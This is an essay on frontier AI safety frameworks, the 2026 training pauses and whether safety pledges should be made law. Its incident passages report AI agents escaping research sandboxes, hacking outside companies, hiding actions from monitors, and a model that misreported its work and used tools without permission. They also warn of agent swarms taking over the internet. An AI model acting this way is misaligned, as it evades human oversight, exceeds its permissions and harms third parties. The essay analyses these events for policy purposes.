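The frameworks differ more over what a company may do when a competitor releases a dangerous model without safeguards. OpenAI added a clause about this in April 2025, writing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" in such a case. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a "more protective" level. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

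The passage METR quotes from Meta has no such clause, but Meta's definition of a threshold may have a similar effect. The definition depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a competitor's model already gives attackers the same help, Meta could argue that its own model doesn't uniquely enable the attack and so doesn't reach the threshold. It is unknown whether Meta would make this argument.

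Google DeepMind makes a more limited point, acknowledging, according to ConductAtlas's summary, that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them too. That is true of almost any safeguard, and by itself it doesn't excuse a company from stopping. Anthropic once had the firmest position of the four on this question but has since changed it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

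Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, was the model for many of the others. Anthropic explained, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, that the policy implicitly required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what other developers did.

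Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February and removed that commitment. The company explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, and if one pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The developer that pauses also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic writes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

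The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will maintain or improve its existing protections for models that could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, regardless of what its competitors do. For more advanced models, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its systems won't cause a catastrophe, but says it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations on its own.

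In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve what it calls highly capable models, which could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument about their own, it will wait until its safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

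This leaves out the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has poor safeguards. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. It does promise a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, but this would not necessarily involve a delay.

#### Marginal risk

When Anthropic goes ahead despite a high level of risk across the industry, it may rely on what it calls a marginal risk analysis, which estimates how much its own models add to the danger from other models. Suppose competitors' models already create a 5% chance of the biological attack in the earlier example. Anthropic's new model would carry a 2% risk if it were the only one available, but releasing it raises the total to only 5.5% because most attackers could use a competitor's model instead. Anthropic would have to stop if the limit were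 1% for each model considered alone, but under a marginal analysis it might proceed because its model adds only half a percentage point.

That reasoning is sound for one decision, but ten companies making the same decision one after another could add five percentage points between them, even though each added little. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission, when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision. Otherwise the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy make the final decision.

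The one real advantage of the new approach is that Anthropic's staff have less reason to understate risk. A company that must stop when risk passes a fixed limit has a reason to find that its risk is just below that limit. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, and such a finding no longer forces it to stop. The company will publish risk reports every three to six months, and it will arrange outside review of any report that covers a highly capable model and omits important information from the public version. Readers may therefore learn more about the risks than they did under the old policy, although Anthropic has promised to do less about them.

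#### The criticism

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call this the policy's most significant update yet and note that the old version included a commitment to pause. Reaction outside the company was often harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that all laboratories' promises were worthless. He also asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

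Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and it published its reasons, as the Seoul pledge requires. It also changed the rule before competitors' behaviour forced it to. But it already had competitors in 2023, and if it had meant to pause only when others did the same, it could have written that condition into the first version. People who relied on the unconditional wording have good reason to complain. Because the company withdrew the promise before it became difficult to keep, we cannot know whether it would have kept it.

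A smaller change in April 2026 added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, which any company can do without a policy. Anthropic did pause seven months later.

### The halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in the second half of 2026, after a series of incidents in which several companies' models broke into outside systems during testing or otherwise got around human instructions. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these incidents.

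| Halt | What stopped | How long | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models, including its largest planned run | Two weeks for some training; the largest run restarted on 28 August | Yes |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Yes, on 1 October |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The planned October release | No end date | No release; OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model |
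| Anthropic, November | The initial training of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for training | No; training is due to begin in January |

#### OpenAI's training pauses

The August pause was the closest the Seoul clause came to working as intended. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also moved resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a recent security incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold. That threshold requires safeguards during development, so the written framework gave OpenAI a reason to slow down. The safeguards were also expensive, with the new monitoring adding about 20% to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin,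 2026).

Constantin also reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra had come close to the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold. The rewrite could loosen the rules to allow Astra's release, or tighten them because OpenAI has learned something. OpenAI's other actions suggest tightening, at least in part. But OpenAI says it classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later, with limits on its cyber abilities. The pledge allows this if safeguards reduce the risk enough, and OpenAI judged that they did.

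OpenAI paused training again on 20 September. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown software flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

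OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, had disclosed further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The 11-day pause did produce real repairs, but the late announcement gave outsiders no chance to object to the evidence for restarting before training resumed.

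#### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra became public on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it would continue a task without permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* and praises OpenAI for cancelling the release and being open about it.

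This was a costly decision, and Mowshowitz thought it left Anthropic in a strong position. But it is weaker evidence about the Seoul promise, because the company's safety and commercial interests both favored it. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that helped a few of them build weapons.

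OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes such decisions as part of a regular process, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. No outside body has a vote in these decisions. The company writes that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review them and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

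#### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he explains that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He adds that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay.

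Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop its successors.

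Anthropic's policy probably didn't require any of this. Its promise to delay when it is ahead applies only if no competitor is close, and Amodei describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. In February, Anthropic warned that a developer pausing alone could make the world less safe. That warning is compatible with a short delay, which is unlikely to make the company lose its place, but the company treats a pause it chooses differently from one it has promised in advance.

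The delay also came amid growing criticism from AI safety researchers and campaigners, whom *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes as once the company's closest allies. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, only eleven days after the company listed on the stock market, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading can't show that the delay caused the rise, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that shareholders will always punish a company for stopping.

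Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, so someone from outside may at least see the evidence. A pressing question for them is whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for a highly capable model, which the company itself will decide. METR, which Anthropic had invited to study its internal data, estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. This sounds very like the threshold, but the threshold uses the pace of 2018 to 2024 as its baseline and covers AI capabilities as a whole, so the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed it.

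*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise is much harder to test than the one the company dropped in February, because it depends on a belief rather than a threshold.

The cases of 2026 show that companies sometimes stop without a law making them. OpenAI gave up a finished model, and both companies accepted delays in a race they want to win. But the companies themselves chose when to stop, how long to wait and what evidence would let them start again. The two training pauses that have ended lasted weeks or less, and Anthropic's is planned at six weeks or more. The Seoul clause could require a company to stop for as long as the danger lasts, even if its competitors overtake it, and no developer has yet done that.

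## The case for binding commitments

A developer that stops development alone loses time and sales to competitors that carry on. A law could require all of them to stop at the same point, which is why many people want to make the Seoul commitments binding. Supporters of a law also argue that governments have little bargaining power over companies that can withdraw from their commitments at any time, and that people exposed to a risk should have a say in how large it is. These arguments are independent, so someone who believes that competition makes AI safer might still want a law for one of the other reasons.

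### Competition

The argument from competition has four premises:

1. Safety work costs a developer time and money.
2. A rival that skips the work can release its models sooner and take customers.
3. Each developer would keep a safety promise if it knew that the others would, but a voluntary pledge can't assure it of that.
4. A legal penalty can make cutting corners unprofitable for all of them at once.

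If the first three are true, a voluntary promise will erode even if everyone who signed it was sincere. The reasoning is easier to check in a small game where two firms have signed a safety pledge and each decides in private whether to keep it. Each cell gives the firm's profit and then its rival's.

| | Rival keeps the pledge | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps the pledge** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
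| **Firm cuts corners** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If a firm's rival keeps its safety pledge, the firm earns 10 by cutting corners and 8 by keeping its own pledge. If the rival cuts corners, the firm earns 5 by doing the same and 3 by being careful. Cutting corners earns 2 more in either case, so both firms do it and earn 5 each, when they could have earned 8 each by keeping their pledges. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies.

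A law reverses the choice if the expected penalty for cutting corners, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator catches the offender, is above 2. If that chance is 20%, the fine must exceed 10, which is as much as the firm could earn by cheating. If it is 50%, a fine above 4 is enough. A government can therefore make a law work with better inspection as well as bigger fines.

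Under such a law, each firm would earn 8 instead of 5. A company that asks the government to regulate it may simply want the outcome it can't reach alone.

#### When customers reward safety

The result depends on the assumed payoffs. Suppose customers prefer careful developers, so that a firm earns an extra 3 if it keeps the pledge. If its rival is careful, the firm now earns 11 by keeping the pledge and 10 by cutting corners. If its rival cuts corners, it earns 6 by keeping the pledge and 5 by cutting corners. Keeping the pledge earns 1 more in both cases, so the argument for a law fails.

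David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thinks the real market already works somewhat like this. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he wrote that developers face massive product liability if a model enables a damaging cyberattack, and that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably. Employees can reward safety too. Amodei wrote in November that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

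These rewards work only if people can see which firms are cheating. Suppose a firm in the game that cheats secretly also collects the extra 3 unless its customers find out. Honesty is then the better choice only if the chance of discovery is above two-thirds. If the chance is 20%, the extra business has to be worth more than 10, just as the fine does. Reputation and law both depend on detection, but a regulator, unlike a customer, can demand documents.

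Customers also have little reason to punish a developer for dangers to other people, such as a model's help in making a pathogen. Liability could fill part of that gap because victims could sue, but no court can collect more than a company and its insurers have. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) estimates that one possible disaster, a swarm of AI agents taking over much of the internet, could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

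#### When the firms meet again

Developers release models every few months, so they play the game many times. If a firm cheats today, its rival may never be careful again. With the payoffs in the table, the cheating firm gains 2 once and then loses 3 in every later round. If there is no known last round, two firms can sustain the pledge without a law as long as each values the next round at least 40% as much as the present one, which most businesses do.

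This is probably the best theoretical case against premise 3, but it works only if each firm notices when the other cheats and there is a next round in which to retaliate. A firm that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead has little reason to fear retaliation. People who worry about AI that builds its own successors fear this kind of race.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI, in which only the winner matters. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a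 disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A higher µ means that skill matters more in the race and skimping on safety matters less.

The simplest version assumes that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The price is a greater danger of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the price, so

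*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*),

or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that reducing the number of teams, for instance by merging them, and building trust between those that remain would usually help.

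They also found that the danger rises when teams know more about capabilities. With two hostile teams and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and about 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. This complicates the case for more disclosure by companies, but the result concerns only information about capability. A law could require developers to publish their safeguards without revealing how strong their next model is.

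The model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. If a law forced both teams in the 50% example to be completely safe, they would slow down equally and each would win as often as before. Each team's expected payoff would double, from 0.25 to 0.5, because no victory would end in disaster. Both teams would therefore gain from the binding rule, as both firms do in the two-firm game.

#### What the model assumes

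These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or *e* for the AI industry. The model also assumes that safety measures always slow a team down, that there is one race with one winner, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that all teams dislike each other equally. The first assumption is doubtful in some cases, because a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell.

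*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points to another assumption, that a disaster hurts every firm equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models a race in which the firm that skips precautions bears the risk itself. Firms then take precautions partly out of self-interest, which weakens the case for a law. Real accidents fall between these two cases. A developer whose agents attack another company may face lawsuits and lose customers, but a pandemic would also harm developers who had been careful.

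Researchers disagree about whether fear of a shared catastrophe would slow an AI race. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner's advantage is so valuable that players race no matter how large the catastrophe is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, better information about the danger might achieve some of what a law would, but it would have to persuade every serious competitor, including the most reckless.

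#### Could companies make their own deal?

Companies could try to escape the dilemma by contract. *Coordinated Pausing* describes several ways to do this, from voluntary pauses to legally required ones. Lawfare, an American legal publication, reports that one developer has said it would halt its most lucrative work if its competitors verifiably did the same, which is almost exactly the promise in premise 3.

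American antitrust law is an obstacle to agreements between AI companies to slow development. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a court could treat a joint slowdown as a deal between competitors to restrict output, and existing exemptions give only partial protection. The law firm therefore sees a need for government involvement and possibly new legislation. Companies that obey the same safety statute don't have this problem, because they don't need an agreement with each other.

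Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption and let the companies write their own contract. That would answer part of the competition argument without a mandatory safety rule. But the contract would not bind a developer that refused to sign, and under the logic of the game that developer could profit from everyone else's restraint.

### Leverage

After the Seoul summit, Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, argued that governments were negotiating in the wrong order. He wants them to give regulators the power to keep products off the market first, and then work out detailed standards with companies. Without that power, he argued, companies lose little by rejecting a voluntary standard. "They can simply decide to walk away," he told Computer Weekly for its *AI Seoul Summit review*. He fears that if governments wait, they will inherit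 rules written by the industry and lack the power to change them.

Davies's claim that companies had "all the leverage" was no longer quite true by 2026. The American government had used export controls to suspend a released model, and it can set conditions on what it buys. But Congress created those powers for other purposes. A safety regulator would at least have criteria that companies could read in advance.

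#### Testing the medicines analogy

Davies cites the pharmaceutical industry as an example. He says governments set a high bar for drug approval and empowered regulators to judge the evidence, without waiting for an evidence base. The companies contributed to the testing regime but never set its terms. Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute made the same comparison, saying that nobody would ask drug laboratories to write their own voluntary rules.

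American history supports him on the order of events. A 1938 law required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, long before the government had detailed standards for clinical trials. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, thought the evidence inadequate and used her power to hold the drug back while she asked for more. It never went on general sale in the United States. Congress didn't require proof that a drug works until 1962.

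Davies is less convincing on whether governments acted without waiting for evidence, since they mostly acted only after people had died. The 1938 law followed a liquid medicine that killed more than a hundred people, and the 1962 law followed thalidomide. In Britain, drug companies agreed from 1964 not to market a new medicine without approval from an expert committee that had no legal powers. They largely complied until a 1968 licensing law replaced this voluntary arrangement. The companies could have withdrawn, but the recent thalidomide disaster and the likelihood that Parliament would legislate if they did probably helped to keep them in.

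AI models also differ from drugs as products. A drug's chemistry stays the same after approval, and researchers can count how many patients in a trial recover or fall ill. AI developers often update their models, users connect them to new tools, and the worst harm might come from one determined person whom no trial would include. A regulator could still demand evidence, but passing a test would mean less for a model than for a drug.

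Approval before sale may also come too late. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) recommends a barrier like the one for medicines, which would leave laboratories free to experiment but require thorough testing before public release. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of an internal test, and most ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. A barrier at the point of sale would not have stopped them. Medical regulators also control experiments on people before a drug goes on sale, which the article does not mention. The equivalent for AI would be rules on training, internal testing and internal use.

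In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposes that governments should be able to block unsafe models. He evidently wants them to have this power without the delays of drug regulation. He puts the usual regulatory process for a medicine at seven to eight years, which would not suit AI because it would outlast many generations of models. He also complains that drug regulators are too slow to cope with what AI might discover.

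#### The danger of acting too early

A regulator with power but no settled standards might use that power badly. Karnofsky (2024) warns in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that the main risks are still poorly understood and that premature regulation could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress. In his June essay, Amodei gives a similar reason why Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. He writes that a detailed law in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless paperwork while missing the most important dangers. He thinks the risks are now clear enough to justify more than transparency laws.

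Davies can reply that a power to refuse is different from a detailed rule. Kelsey didn't need Congress to tell her which studies to ask for. But a broad power depends heavily on the people who use it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made this objection to Amodei's later proposals. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complained that Amodei wrote pages on aligning AI and nothing on aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it.

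Amodei had addressed part of this concern in June. His proposal would let the government block a model only for risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It also calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. With limits like these, and a right to challenge a refusal in court, a government could have power over developers without being free to punish companies it dislikes.

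### Legitimacy

The third argument concerns who bears the risk, and it would hold even if every developer were careful and honest. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will never have bought it or owned shares in the company that made it, and they will have had no way to opt out. If society should set the limits on risk, as Koessler and colleagues argue, those people should have some control over them, which in a democracy they usually get through laws. They can complain if a company breaks a voluntary promise, but they have no control over what it promises.

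Jamie Moles, a manager at the cybersecurity firm ExtraHop, took the opposite view in Computer Weekly. He wouldn't trust politicians with short-term outlooks to regulate long-term problems they don't fully understand, and he preferred that company leaders state publicly what they will do. Yet he accepted that companies with so much invested in AI aren't always best placed to know when to stop. Politicians don't understand the details of aircraft engines either, but they regulate them by setting the aim and appointing specialists, whom they can question and replace.

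The argument faces a harder problem when an elected government decides against binding rules. President Trump, who won an election, chose a voluntary accord. Legitimacy requires a public decision about the risk, but that decision may not be strict. The argument best supports a law where a legislature has left the matter to companies without really deciding it. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes American legislation in roughly those terms, as largely stalled.

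#### What the public wants

Stanton reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and quotes a judgment that voters in the midterm elections were "unhappy about AI". That is good evidence that voters are discontented, but weak evidence that they support any particular law, since they may be worried about extinction, a cyberattack or losing a job. Amodei's June essay treats hostility to data centres as largely an expression of wider economic anxieties. Someone who is angry about a data centre may have no opinion on whether a regulator should approve new models.

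The wording of a survey matters for the same reason. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that laboratories should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that they should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous ones. Both questions concern what companies should do, so a supporter of the Seoul pledge could agree with both and still oppose a law. Experts also can't represent the public in an argument about the public's right to decide. It would be more useful to ask voters whether the government should be able to block a model that fails a safety test, even if this delays products they want.

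Some lawmakers who have passed laws on frontier AI evidently don't think those laws are enough. In September 2026 the lead lawmakers behind three such state laws asked AI companies to work together, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They called coordinated efforts to slow frontier AI development "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe.

### Rivals abroad

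A national law does not bind foreign developers, so it can leave domestic firms worse off without making their foreign rivals more careful. In the two-firm game, without a law, a domestic firm and a foreign one both cut corners and earn 5 each. If a law makes only the domestic firm careful, that firm's earnings fall to 3, while the foreign firm still cuts corners and earns 10.

Trump wants the United States to keep its lead over China in AI, and told reporters that "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. A law can cover foreign companies that sell in the country, as drug laws cover imported medicines, but not a model that a Chinese company uses only in China.

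ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether Chinese developers would keep up their pace if American developers slowed down. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans so closely, by training on the answers of American models and copying proven methods. If American companies each held new models back for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power or on automated research would reduce the American lead more, but probably not eliminate it.

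These are rough estimates, and Chinese companies can also benefit from theft, smuggled chips and loose talk, which a delayed release wouldn't prevent. Delaying a release also doesn't slow work inside the laboratory. Still, on this analysis, the strength of the objection depends on the length of the delay. A law that sets American developers back a few weeks is unlikely to give China the lead, but a halt of a year or more might.

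An agreement with China would answer the objection more fully, if each side could verify it. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect, but left out underground tests, which they couldn't. From outside, a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks just like one where a model is answering routine questions. A domestic regulator can send inspectors into the building, so the difficulty of verifying a treaty does not mean that a national law would be unenforceable.

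The same article describes a race model from Belgium's KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leading country pauses while the one behind it sprints to catch up. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, but not when its chip supply is cut. If this is right, giving Beijing evidence about dangerous incidents could protect a careful leader better than export controls alone.

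### What developers have asked for

Some of the strongest support for the competition argument comes from employees of the competing companies. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked outside companies, AI workers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed it, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark among the signatories.

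The signatories, who feel the pressure at work, concede premise 3 when they write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down, but they don't ask for a pause or for binding safety rules. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's copy of the letter, they say only that the world "may need the option to buy time", so someone who opposed every current bill could have signed it.

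Their employers had been moving in the same direction. By mid-July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published proposals that included third-party testing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei's relied most on compulsion, calling for mandatory tests and a government power to block releases. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Anthropic's detailed version would apply only to the largest developers.

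In his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei gives two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had begun to speed up the research that produces better AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He thinks a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He argues that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

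The first step in Dario Amodei's plan is embedded evaluators, which he wants governments to require at other frontier companies too. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, including China's. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he calls regulation of all American frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing" because it also covers those unwilling to cooperate. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that, because laws take time to pass, he wants companies to coordinate voluntarily in the meantime.

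Amodei accepts that voluntary commitments can't restrain a competitor who won't make them, but he doesn't accept that developers should stop or that governments should have passed strict rules earlier. He wants a coordinated slowdown that gives developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and he doesn't offer to bear the cost alone. The Seoul pledge was stricter on this point because its promise to halt had no exception for companies that would lose money by halting.

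Sacks thought the request unnecessary. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. Vice President Vance suspected "a bit of a Trojan horse" and found it strange that companies were begging for regulation, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. The same article noted that no company supporting the plan had named a model it would delay. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed something that autumn, which partly answers this criticism. Sacks's claim of a duopoly looks weaker now, because two companies can't set the industry's pace when a third is so close to them. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and Google says the last of them leads a ranking of coding agents.

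In one of his November proposals, Amodei asks Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build its successors, as Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* also reports. His company, Anthropic, has a voluntary waiting period of 14 days. The competition argument predicts a gap like this, because a company that waits three months falls behind unless its competitors wait too. A critic could reasonably answer that if safety takes at least 60 days, Anthropic is accepting a risk that it thinks the law should forbid.

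## The case for voluntary frameworks

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is partly an experiment, because nobody knows yet how long such a wait needs to be. Supporters of voluntary frameworks think AI rules should start this way, with a company trying a measure, learning how burdensome it is and whether it helps, and changing it without waiting for a legislature.

Supporters of voluntary frameworks make four main arguments, which concern knowledge, experiment, reach and cost. Some want the frameworks to prepare the way for a law, while others hope they will make one unnecessary. The arguments make a much stronger case that pledges are useful before a law than that they can replace one.

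### Knowledge

The argument from knowledge has four premises:

1. Tests and safeguards for frontier models change faster than a legislature can amend a statute.
2. Developers know more about these tests and safeguards than anyone else.
3. A rule written without that knowledge, or left in place after it goes out of date, will create useless work and may miss the real danger.
4. A company can correct its own framework within weeks.

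If all four claims are true, developers should write the rules, at least for now. Chris McClean, who leads digital ethics at the consultancy Avanade, told Computer Weekly after the Seoul summit that regulation "has never been able to keep up with innovation" and that industry shouldn't let governments lead the discussion. Jamie Moles of ExtraHop thought the technology needed to develop further before governments intervened.

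The forecaster Wildeford makes a more careful case for voluntary commitments in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. To write binding rules, lawmakers would have to anticipate harms that researchers don't yet understand well and require safeguards that are themselves new. As a warning, he cites the US National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. A full study can take more than four or five years, and Wildeford argues that the delays and lawsuits have held up clean energy projects, harming the environment the law was meant to help.

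The first premise is hard to dispute. Anthropic has issued five versions of its safety policy since February 2026, and no legislature works at that speed. But quick revision also makes it easy for a company to weaken its commitments, and one of those versions removed the promise to pause. The second premise has a similar drawback, because the people who know most about a model's safeguards usually work for the company that wants to sell the model.

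Critics mostly answer that a law can set the duty without prescribing the method. Without naming a particular test, a statute could require developers to test every new model for help with biological weapons before their own staff use it, and to let an outsider check the results. A standards body could then update the list of acceptable tests. In November 2026, a panel of experts convened by California's governor proposed something similar. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel recommended adopting state safety and security standards that refer to national and international ones, and having licensed independent auditors test the models.

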